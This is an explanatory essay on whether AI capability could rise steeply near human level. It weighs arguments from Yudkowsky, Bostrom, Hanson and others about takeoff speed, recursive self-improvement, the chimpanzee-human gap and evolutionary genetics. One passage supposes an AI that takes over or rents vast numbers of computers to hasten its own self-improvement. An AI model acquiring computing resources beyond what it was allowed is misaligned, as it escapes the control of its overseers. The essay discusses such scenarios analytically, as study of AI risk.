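# Is a steep rise in AI capability near human level plausible? The arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom

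## What is meant by a steep curve near human level

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how fast it will improve as it nears human ability. One view is that its ability will rise very steeply near that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this view in essays from 2008 onward, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, in *Superintelligence* (2014).

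Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that the step from AI as able as a dull person to AI as able as a genius could be short, and that progress would continue beyond that. They gave three reasons. First, human minds differ very little from one another compared with the minds of different species. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky called the distance from "village idiot" to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Second, humans outstripped the other apes quickly by evolutionary standards. Third, neither knew of any reason for progress to slow down at human level in particular.

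### What goes on the axes

A capability curve plots what a system can do against time, or against the effort and computing power people put into it. The vertical axis can show a score on one task, an index of general ability, or an effect on the world such as economic output. These choices matter because the same history can look smooth on one pair of axes and abrupt on another.

Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a fixed chess program given exponentially more computing power searches only linearly deeper, and that its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) also rises roughly linearly. The rating can be written as R = a + b·log₂C, where C is computing power and b is the gain from each doubling. Plotted against C, the rating flattens out. But if C doubles every d years, the rating rises by b/d points a year, so the same progress plotted against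 time is a straight line.

Steady progress can look abrupt when the vertical axis shows results against one opponent. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game. If a program climbs steadily from 1,000 points to 3,000 while playing a grandmaster rated 2,600, its expected score stays under 1 per cent until it reaches about 1,800, then rises from 9 per cent to 91 per cent between 2,200 and 3,000. Someone who saw only those results would think the program had barely improved for years and then improved suddenly.

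Hardware is also only part of the effort. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. The difference came from programmers' work, which a plot against hardware alone leaves out. Some forecasters therefore use "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software.

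Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, according to *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* by the research group AI Impacts. The group found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though it called the evidence weak. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find.

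AI could show the same split. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a "fast" scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely advances. Machines that would have taken human engineers centuries to develop then appear within months, weeks or days. Plotted over those years, AI's cognitive ability would rise quickly but smoothly, while physical technology, which is what people outside the AI companies would see, would stay nearly flat and then rise almost vertically.

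General ability is the hardest thing to plot because it has no agreed unit. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, one session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked how much smarter a faster computer is. A computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time might extend a weather forecast by only a fixed number of days. Both are fair measures of its ability, but they produce curves of different shapes.

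The human range, meaning the span from weak or untrained people to the best person on a given task, also depends on where one draws its ends. When AI Impacts studied how long machines took to cross this range, it measured from beginner to superhuman play for chess and Go, but from untrained to trained people for image classification. Defining "human level" as matching people in every occupation creates a different problem. According to a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, by the time a machine reaches human level in the last occupation, it will probably be far above that level in many others. AI would then seem to "woosh" past the milestone, even if its progress in each occupation had been steady.

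### Steep, discontinuous and soon

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that the curve is steep, that it is discontinuous, and that little calendar time remains. Any of them can be true without the others.

A stretch of the curve is steep when ability rises far faster than it did just before, whether or not there is a sudden jump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander uses Mount Everest to show that a rise can be steep without a jump. Each point on the mountain's face is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still dangerously steep.

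A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called anything above ten years "substantial" and anything above a hundred "large".

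A quantity that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, but it has no discontinuity on this measure because the earlier trend predicts each new point. The group also treated a faster rate as the new trend once it had lasted for two surprising data points in a row. A long steep stretch may therefore count as a jump or two at its start and as ordinary progress after that, so a search for discontinuities can miss much of what worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

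The argument concerns both the time until AI reaches human level and the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) compares these categories with several rival definitions. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Much of what Christiano called slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

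Many writers have used "slow" to mean "smooth", which has caused a lot of confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains that a smooth takeoff may finish sooner than a sharp one, because early AI systems already help to build later ones, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only near the end.

Published forecasts show how the three claims come apart. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. As Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023, Davidson expected that gap to take only about three years to cross, with no break in the curve, and expected human-level AI in about 2043. That is a steep and continuous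 curve which, when Davidson drew it, lay two decades off. Others have combined the claims differently. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early start makes a gradual takeoff more likely, partly because only a handful of leading laboratories would need to coordinate. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

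### Two causes of steepness

One possible cause of a steep curve near human level is that small design changes there produce large gains in ability. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave the reasoning in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017): human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals, which might suggest that moving a machine across the human range takes little engineering effort. Grace doubted this inference because people would differ noticeably in ability however hard the brain was to improve, so their differences are weak evidence of how hard improvement is. She also noted that computers had taken decades to go from mediocre to expert in many fields.

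Suppose machine ability moves along a scale of brain designs at a constant rate r, and the human range has width w on that scale. Machines then cross the human range in w/r years, so if w is small they cross it quickly without any acceleration. The curve turns steep only when the vertical axis shows something like usefulness to an employer, which may change little below the human range and a great deal inside it. Yudkowsky's remark about Einstein concerns the size of w. Turning it into a forecast also requires the unstated assumption that engineers move along the scale at a fairly even pace, and much of the later argument is about that assumption.

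The other possible cause is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the work that makes the next one better. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places early in the idea's history. The classic statement came from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine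 within the twentieth century.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument shows only that the machine could design a better one, not how much better or what resources the design would take. Yudkowsky approached this question by using the nuclear chain reaction as a simple process to start from, and warned against reading it as an argument by analogy. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k further units. If k stays below 1, one initial unit leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) units, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

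Yudkowsky described a scenario for each case. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI that puts w units of work into itself gets back log(w), then log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is a million, the first and second rounds each return about 13.8 units, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In the "combustion", a view Yudkowsky roughly ascribed to the economist Robin Hanson, AI joins an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually until output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. In the "explosion", k is well above 1. An AI could use its gains to get the equivalent of larger brains or faster neurons, which human inventors could never do with the gains from agriculture or science.

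In the same paper, Yudkowsky uses a cruder calculation to show that anyone who plots a trend against calendar time implicitly assumes researchers of constant speed. Suppose human researchers double computer speed every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves run on the computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. In continuous form, the researchers' own experienced time x obeys dx/dt = eˣ, which gives x = −ln(c − t), and speed goes to infinity at the finite date c, though Yudkowsky did not believe the number.

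One way to tell the causes apart is to plot capability against research effort, counting the machines' work along with the people's. The acceleration due to recursive self-improvement then largely disappears, because it came from extra effort. Steepness in the problem itself remains, and it would also appear while humans still did all the research. That steepness is the main subject here, and recursive self-improvement is discussed where Yudkowsky and Bostrom combine the two. Bostrom did so in a formula, which *Superintelligence 6* restates: growth in intelligence equals the optimisation applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the next improvement is. Yudkowsky came to think, as Barnett notes, that a very abrupt takeoff did not need recursive self-improvement.

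### Natural selection as a search for better designs

In this debate, optimisation means any process that searches for better designs. Human engineering is one such process, and so is training a neural network, in which a program adjusts the network's numerical settings a little at a time to reduce its errors.

Natural selection works without a plan. Organisms copy their DNA with occasional mistakes. Most mistakes do nothing or do harm, but a few help the organism leave more surviving offspring, and those mistakes spread. After enough rounds, organisms are far better at reproducing than anything a random string of DNA would build. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect the number of surviving offspring.

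Natural selection is slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. At 25 years per generation, that one change takes about 19,000 years, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. But natural selection is the only process known to have produced human intelligence from something less intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore treated evolutionary history as a curve of capability against accumulated selection, which stands in for effort.

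### What the shape means for warning

Bostrom cared about the speed of takeoff because a slow, gradual one would give governments time to react and let developers test each slightly stronger system before building the next. A steep curve passes through the same stages but leaves less time at each. After a discontinuity, by contrast, the systems developers have already tested may tell them little about the new one. Steepness also makes a lead matter more. Cotra points out that if AI packs centuries of technical progress into a short period, a country six months ahead in AI could be centuries ahead in weapons.

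Progress that looks smooth when measured can still lead to abrupt change. The evaluation group METR has tracked the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which grew roughly exponentially for several years. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that this trend looks incremental but compares it to nuclear fission. The number of new neutrons that each neutron produces also varies continuously, yet a great deal changes when it passes one.

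The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, illustrates why a useful warning of a steep rise would require more than past measurements. Yudkowsky recounts that Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in small steps, and the neutron level rose and then settled after each one. Before the last step, Fermi announced that the level would not settle this time, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. The earlier readings alone suggested that it would level off again. Fermi knew it would not because he had calculated k, the neutron multiplication factor. When Yudkowsky told the story in 2013, nobody had an equivalent calculation for machine intelligence.

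## 2008: Yudkowsky's scale of minds and the gap between chimpanzees and humans

In 2008 Yudkowsky made his case by comparing the differences among people with the differences between species, and the human mind with the mind of the chimpanzee, one of our closest living relatives. He had no calculation like Fermi's to show where a steep rise would begin.

*My Childhood Role Model*, from May 2008, compares two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein, because other people are the only minds we deal with socially. The wide scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continues to the right. Yudkowsky filled the space beyond Einstein with inventions from science fiction, such as a planet-sized brain, while admitting that fiction is not evidence.

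Yudkowsky put Einstein and the village idiot close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He thought any genetic differences between them were minor "engine tweaks", and that the step from chimpanzee to village idiot was far larger. But one reader replied that mice have all three of those parts too. A list of shared parts therefore cannot show that the two people are close together and a chimpanzee is far away. Showing that would require evidence about how the parts differ in size and wiring, and how much those differences matter.

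Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this reaction to a cultural gap between people who had grown up imagining planet-sized minds and people who had not.

Another reader's comment suggests a better explanation, that the two men were measuring different things. Minds can be ranked by the effort it takes to design them or by what they can achieve. The chimpanzee is much further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from Einstein in design effort, because evolution took far longer to cover that distance, but this is less obvious for achievement. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two rankings would differ much. He also thought achievement was a poor guide to the mind behind it, because if one of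 two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, the other would look far more intelligent to historians.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, added dates to both in a 2016 introduction to superintelligence. On both scales machines gain two points a year, and only the spacing of the milestones differs.

| Milestone | Wide human range: points | Year reached | Narrow human range: points | Year reached |
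|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

Machines take 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein if the human range is wide, but only five if it is narrow. In the narrow case, they go from an average person to Einstein in the last of those five years, and by 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. Progress never speeds up in this example, but someone who judged machines on the everyday scale would see no progress until 2050 and then see them cross the whole scale in five years.

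Alexander based the narrow version on evolutionary history. By his figures, getting from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees took about 50 million years and major changes in brain structure, while getting from chimpanzees to humans took about five million years and minor changes. Getting from ordinary humans to Einstein took no further evolution.

Alexander's points do not follow these figures closely. He put rats at 30 and chimpanzees at 60, so if points tracked evolutionary time, the next five million years would add only three points. The village idiot would then be at 63 instead of 90, and machines would reach that level 18 months after matching a chimpanzee. The example explains well how a short distance becomes a short time, but it is not evidence that the distance is short or that engineers would cover it at an even pace.

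### A threshold or a cascade

In his December 2008 post "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that the curve of AI capability would turn sharply upward, a stronger claim than that AI would cross the human range quickly at a steady pace. The post was part of an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

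Yudkowsky observed that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet differ enormously in what they can do. He said this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, much as a machine might become far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. If so, AI developers might see modest gains for years, then a leap after a few final changes.

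He called the suggestion light partly because the two lineages separated millions of years ago, long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation. The gap might be the sum of many changes, each of which made the next more likely, a possibility he had described the week before in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He guessed that our ancestors' skill at modelling one another improved their models of themselves, which eventually made language possible. Language, he thought, then led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He admitted that the order of these events is unclear from the fossil record.

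On the cascade reading, human ancestors came upon a series of improvements that lay close together, and constant pressure from natural selection carried them through one after another. As Yudkowsky put it, "we fell up the stairs". He saw a similar pattern in later history, when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

If there is a threshold, whoever finds the missing component for AI gets the whole leap at once, which would be a discontinuity. If there was a cascade, AI developers would find a series of improvements, and outsiders could see some of them before the rest arrived. The curve would then be steep but unbroken, although Yudkowsky noted that from far enough away a cascade also looks like a jump. The evidence cannot settle which reading is right, because he had only "a sample size of one", and it came from a process very different from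 human thought.

Yudkowsky also pointed out a flaw in the comparison with a gear. An engineer can add a machine's missing gear last, but natural selection cannot work this way, because every generation has to survive and reproduce with the brain it has. If a few late changes made humans so much more capable, those changes must have improved a brain that already worked, and anyone who believes in the threshold has to say what the changes were. Yudkowsky thought one obvious candidate was reflection, the brain's ability to model or control itself.

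Another possibility is that our ancestors already had most of the necessary brainpower and began to use it differently because they became more curious. AI developers choose what their systems work on, so they would not have to wait for such a change in motives. The history of AI would then have no matching jump, but machines would be more useful at early stages than human prehistory suggests.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that relying on the threshold alone would have made a simpler story, but he preferred to give several reasons for a steep rise, any of which might be enough. For example, an AI might calculate that its planned self-improvements will take 50 years, and then take over or rent a huge number of computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the 50 years would shrink to five. Yudkowsky expected the steepest part of the rise to begin once an AI understood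 the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

Yudkowsky's main reason was recursive self-improvement, which he explained by comparing two ways of owning a bond. Someone who spends the interest has collected y = mt after t years, where m is the yearly interest. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holdings grow as e^(mt), because dy/dt = my. At 5 per cent, one bond pays out the value of five bonds over a century if the owner spends the interest, but grows to about 148 bonds if the owner reinvests it.

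Natural selection did not get better at producing brains as the brains improved, whereas an AI that rewrites itself can use each improvement to help make the next, much as reinvested interest earns more interest. Human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd to get the same curve once the brains were improving too. He expected self-improvement either to peter out or to explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

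A commenter objected that the equation contains no keyhole, because m can take any value. If m is 0.03 a year, ability doubles every 23 years. If it is 0.7, ability doubles about once a year, and if it is 250, about once a day. The curve has the same shape in each case, and no value of m separates slow growth from fast growth.

The commenter was right about that equation. Yudkowsky's claim makes more sense for a wider family of equations, dy/dt = m·yᵃ, where a measures how strongly present ability helps with the next improvement. Suppose y starts at 1 and m is again 5 per cent a year. After a century, ability reaches about 12 if a is 0.5, about 148 if a is 1, and about 1,000 if a is 1.1. Growth is steadily exponential only if a is exactly 1, so there is a keyhole in that sense.

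But missing it need not lead to either outcome Yudkowsky described. When a is 0.5, growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. When a is 1.1, ability goes to infinity, but only after 200 years. The timing still depends on m, which nobody had estimated.

Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if he could not predict the path. He replied that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing an object's path, as with an asteroid that might hit the Earth. He argued that self-improvement could run at a vast range of speeds, and only a small part of that range would match the pace at which humans react.

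How small that part is depends on the assumed range. If the doubling time could be anything from a minute to a million years, with each tenfold range equally likely, the probability that it falls between a month and 30 years would be about one in five, which is too high to dismiss. The speed also would not be random because, as the same commenter noted, people would do the early work of improving the AI and would build its parts, which would tie it to a human pace at first.

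### Hanson's reply

Two days after "Hard Takeoff", Hanson replied that being able to write down a model of explosive growth is little reason to expect such growth. He drew a comparison with a start-up that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them show either very slow or explosive growth. The start-up then asks for money because the explosive cases would be so profitable. Hanson argued that investors should be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Few species or nations grow a thousandfold either.

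Hanson also denied that feedback would make AI unusual. A larger population produces more inventors, and better transport allows more specialisation, including among the people who improve transport. Economists' models of growth contain many such loops. He thought a basic cause of diminishing returns was that people make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky answered that recursion meant, more specifically, that the final product changes the design of whatever is doing the improving, as when minds make minds. Hanson thought his transport example fitted that description.

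The debate had opened with a historical test case, the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build still better tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Hanson suggested that if a small group could race ahead through self-improvement, this one should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from many people as well as a few large ones. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains largely to how quickly each one's output fed back into further improvement.

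Engelbart's failure is a single case, and his tools didn't change his team's brains, so it is weak evidence about a machine that can redesign its own mind. It is better evidence against the idea that a good feedback loop is enough by itself to produce a steep rise in capability.

Hanson thought growth had accelerated in three jumps, which came with humans, farming and industry. He considered another jump more likely than a smooth acceleration, but he expected the whole world to share in it. Chimpanzees could not copy what humans had learned, whereas ideas about farming and industry spread to other people. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore about whether others would be able to copy the advances made by AI, as they had with farming and industry.

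They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to forecast the distant future only with theories that had worked in areas where data are plentiful. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence with theories tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers would have lacked the evidence to do so. This concession weakens Hanson's rule in the case most like the arrival of AI, but it does not make Yudkowsky's alternative more reliable.

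Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had not met diminishing returns, noting that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. Yudkowsky gave a more quantitative version of the argument in 2013.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also recorded outcomes that would count against Yudkowsky's theory. He thought it unlikely, though possible, that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said this would count against him "to some degree". His theory ruled out an AI that improved itself to the level of a very smart human and then got stuck, and one that programmers pushed smoothly past the smartest humans without setting off an explosion.

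Neither man persuaded the other. After a live debate three years later, Hanson wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that a single AI team was quite unlikely to find a design powerful enough to take it from being tiny to dominating the world within weeks.

### Similar brains, different abilities

Yudkowsky's wide scale measures how far apart brain designs are. Forecasting AI progress also requires knowing how far apart they are in performance, and how much engineering it takes to get from one to another. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. It also cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Differences in training could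 explain some of these gaps, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so the gaps do not show how much raw ability varies.

Grace doubts that similar brains make the engineering easy, because every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* raises the same doubt. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but this does not mean that adding a random part would make it better. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of brain-dead people, whose brains often have much the same architecture as anyone else's, though this does not imply that an AI at the level of a dead human would be nearly at the level of a living one.

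This undermines the inference from similar brains to rapid progress, but it doesn't settle how hard it is to cross the human range. Alexander began to doubt his own example in 2017, after reading Grace's evidence of how slowly programs had crossed that range. On Slate Star Codex he tried out a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At the same pace, a project that took five years to match a chimpanzee would need about another 45 to match Einstein.

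Alexander also noted that a wide human range would not be wholly reassuring, because it would mean that evolution had raised intelligence enormously in a short time. That suggests intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. Slow progress from the village idiot to Einstein is therefore compatible with a steep rise, if engineers find whatever evolution found.

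Even with real measurements, the relative size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. Alexander looked at the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The quotient rises fivefold from mouse to chimpanzee and only threefold from chimpanzee to human, but the second step is larger in absolute terms, at 5 points against 2.

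The same thing happens with a learning experiment from the 1960s that a commenter describes in *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*. The study counted how much practice each group needed to learn a task: 1,310 for chimpanzees, 760 for children aged four to six and 138 for the best humans. The children are about as far from the chimpanzees as from the best humans by subtraction, but much closer to the chimpanzees by ratio. Either way, the study is a poor measure of the adult range because the children were so young.

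Intelligence may not lie on a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Measuring that ability with one number requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and equally reasonable weights can give very different results. They expect AI to remain superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field.

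This is a problem for the equation dy/dt = my as well as for the diagram. The two philosophers point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it can be ordered along an axis. A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by choosing something measurable, such as the time an AI needs to complete a particular research project. That time could still fall very steeply, but the forecast would need evidence about that kind of work, and the positions of mice and chimpanzees on a general scale would help little.

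The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains. If they are right, part of the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern human comes from knowledge and equipment that humans built up after their brains had evolved, and Yudkowsky's comparison would overstate how much came from changes to the brain.

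## 2012 to 2013: the argument from the pace of human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky returned to Hanson's objection about diminishing returns and asked whether engineers should expect a curve like the one natural selection followed.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, had pointed out a difficulty with such arguments the year before, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. Our own history could therefore make intelligence look much easier to evolve than it is.

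Yudkowsky's argument has six main premises, though he did not number them himself:

1. Over the past five million years, later gains in our ancestors' intelligence did not take far more selection than earlier ones.
2. Natural selection worked in the same way throughout, so the gains did not come from a better method of design.
3. A good part of the gain came from better brains, and more improvements of that kind remain. It did not all come from something that happens only once, such as the arrival of language.
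4. Engineers find each improvement easier than natural selection did, and their work does not become much harder at a point where natural selection had no trouble.
5. The last stretch of human evolution really was easy, and does not just look easy because we live on a lucky planet.
6. Minds do not suddenly become harder to improve just above human level.

If all six hold, developers who can build a mind like an early human's should reach modern human ability fairly soon and then pass it. A machine that improved itself would move along the same curve faster and faster.

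The premise that natural selection kept working the same way is fairly safe. Yudkowsky noted that no change to the process during mammalian evolution was as fundamental as the origin of sex, which lets offspring combine genes from two parents. The other premises need more defence.

### The time between named fossils

Yudkowsky compared three stages in the evolution of hominids (here, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees). The stages were *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain; *Homo erectus*, which had a larger brain and made tools; and *Homo sapiens*. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each equal gain in intelligence took ten times as long as the one before, the second interval would have lasted 32 million years.

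The dates support the argument only if the two gains were about equal, as Yudkowsky recognised. If the later gain was only a tenth of the earlier one, each unit of improvement would have taken more than five times as long after *Homo erectus* as before it, which is a marked slowdown. Yudkowsky replied that throat shapes, tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes all seemed to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. That was an impression, since none of these measures intelligence directly, and the answer depends more on fossil and brain data than on theory.

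Years are also a poor measure of selection. Scorpions compete partly through their armour, whereas humans compete largely through their brains, so selection on brains probably grew stronger as hominids became cleverer. If it was three times as strong after *Homo erectus*, the later interval is equivalent to 5.4 million years at the earlier strength, compared with 3.2 million for the earlier interval. Equal gains would then have required about 1.7 times as much selection in the later interval. If selection was a thousand times as strong, they would have needed over 500 times as much.

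Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously. He had recently learned of genetic evidence that human genes may have changed a hundred times faster since the start of farming, though he thought much of that change concerned diet and skin colour. The dates show only that progress did not slow drastically per year, so he turned to population genetics to show that it did not slow drastically per unit of selection either.

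### What the genetics of one mutation can show

Suppose carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s surviving offspring for every one that non-carriers leave. By the standard formulas Yudkowsky used, a single new copy of the mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

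Take a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. Its chance of spreading is 2 × 0.03, or 6 per cent, so 94 of every 100 such mutations disappear despite being useful. Since ln(500,000) is about 13.12, a successful one needs 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. The same formulas give much worse odds for smaller advantages:

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
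|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 6 per cent | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

A mutation with a 0.03 per cent advantage would need longer than the 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* to spread, so any mutation that arose and spread in that time must have given its carriers an advantage of at least about 0.04 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that the benefit of each successful mutation cannot have fallen close to zero.

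Evolution would also have slowed if each useful mutation had brought a smaller benefit. If useful mutations keep arising at the same rate, the fitness gained per generation is proportional to the square of a mutation's fitness advantage, s, because a mutation with a smaller advantage is less likely to spread and adds less fitness if it does. A tenfold fall in s would slow progress a hundredfold. Yudkowsky argued that heavy selection on brains is hard to reconcile with steeply falling benefits per mutation, because little evolution would have happened if benefits had fallen that way. Heavy selection would more naturally mean that humans are much smarter than chimpanzees, and that each unit of selection had kept yielding about as much as before.

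The formulas leave out how often useful mutations arise, which is a large gap. If the easy improvements ran out, useful mutations could become ten times rarer while each successful one still gave a 3 per cent advantage. Intelligence would then be getting harder to improve, even though each mutation that spread was as beneficial as before. The only sign would be a slower pace of change, so the argument still depends on the fossil record.

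A small gain in intelligence can also bring a disproportionately large gain in fitness. If everyone wants to mate with the cleverest person available, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest may have many more children. Yudkowsky accepted that such sexual selection would exaggerate the value of small mental improvements, and that an AI working on a scientific problem would not benefit in the same way.

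The figure of 875 generations limits only the pace of changes that depend on one another, because many independent mutations can spread at the same time. If mutation B helps only those who already have mutation A, B cannot spread far until A is common. Five million years is about 200,000 generations, enough for roughly 230 such changes one after another, or somewhat more if each starts to spread before the last has finished.

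Yudkowsky used this limit to explain why human brains could look like enlarged chimpanzee brains even if selection on them had been intense. This explanation weakens his 2008 comparison, because if intense selection would have left the brain's basic layout unchanged, the similarity between the two brains is poor evidence that the human brain took little selection to produce.

### Why brains grew

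Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to better wiring in the human brain or, in computing terms, better algorithms. He did not think that enlarging a chimpanzee's brain fourfold, to human size, would produce a human. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size were all that mattered, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

He drew his evidence about returns from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or other organs. In a species that has settled into a stable way of life, a little extra energy should yield about the same reproductive benefit wherever the body uses it. If energy did more good in the immune system, selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems.

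Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, for example because the animal can already outwit the deer it hunts, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky inferred that better wiring had made extra brain tissue more valuable.

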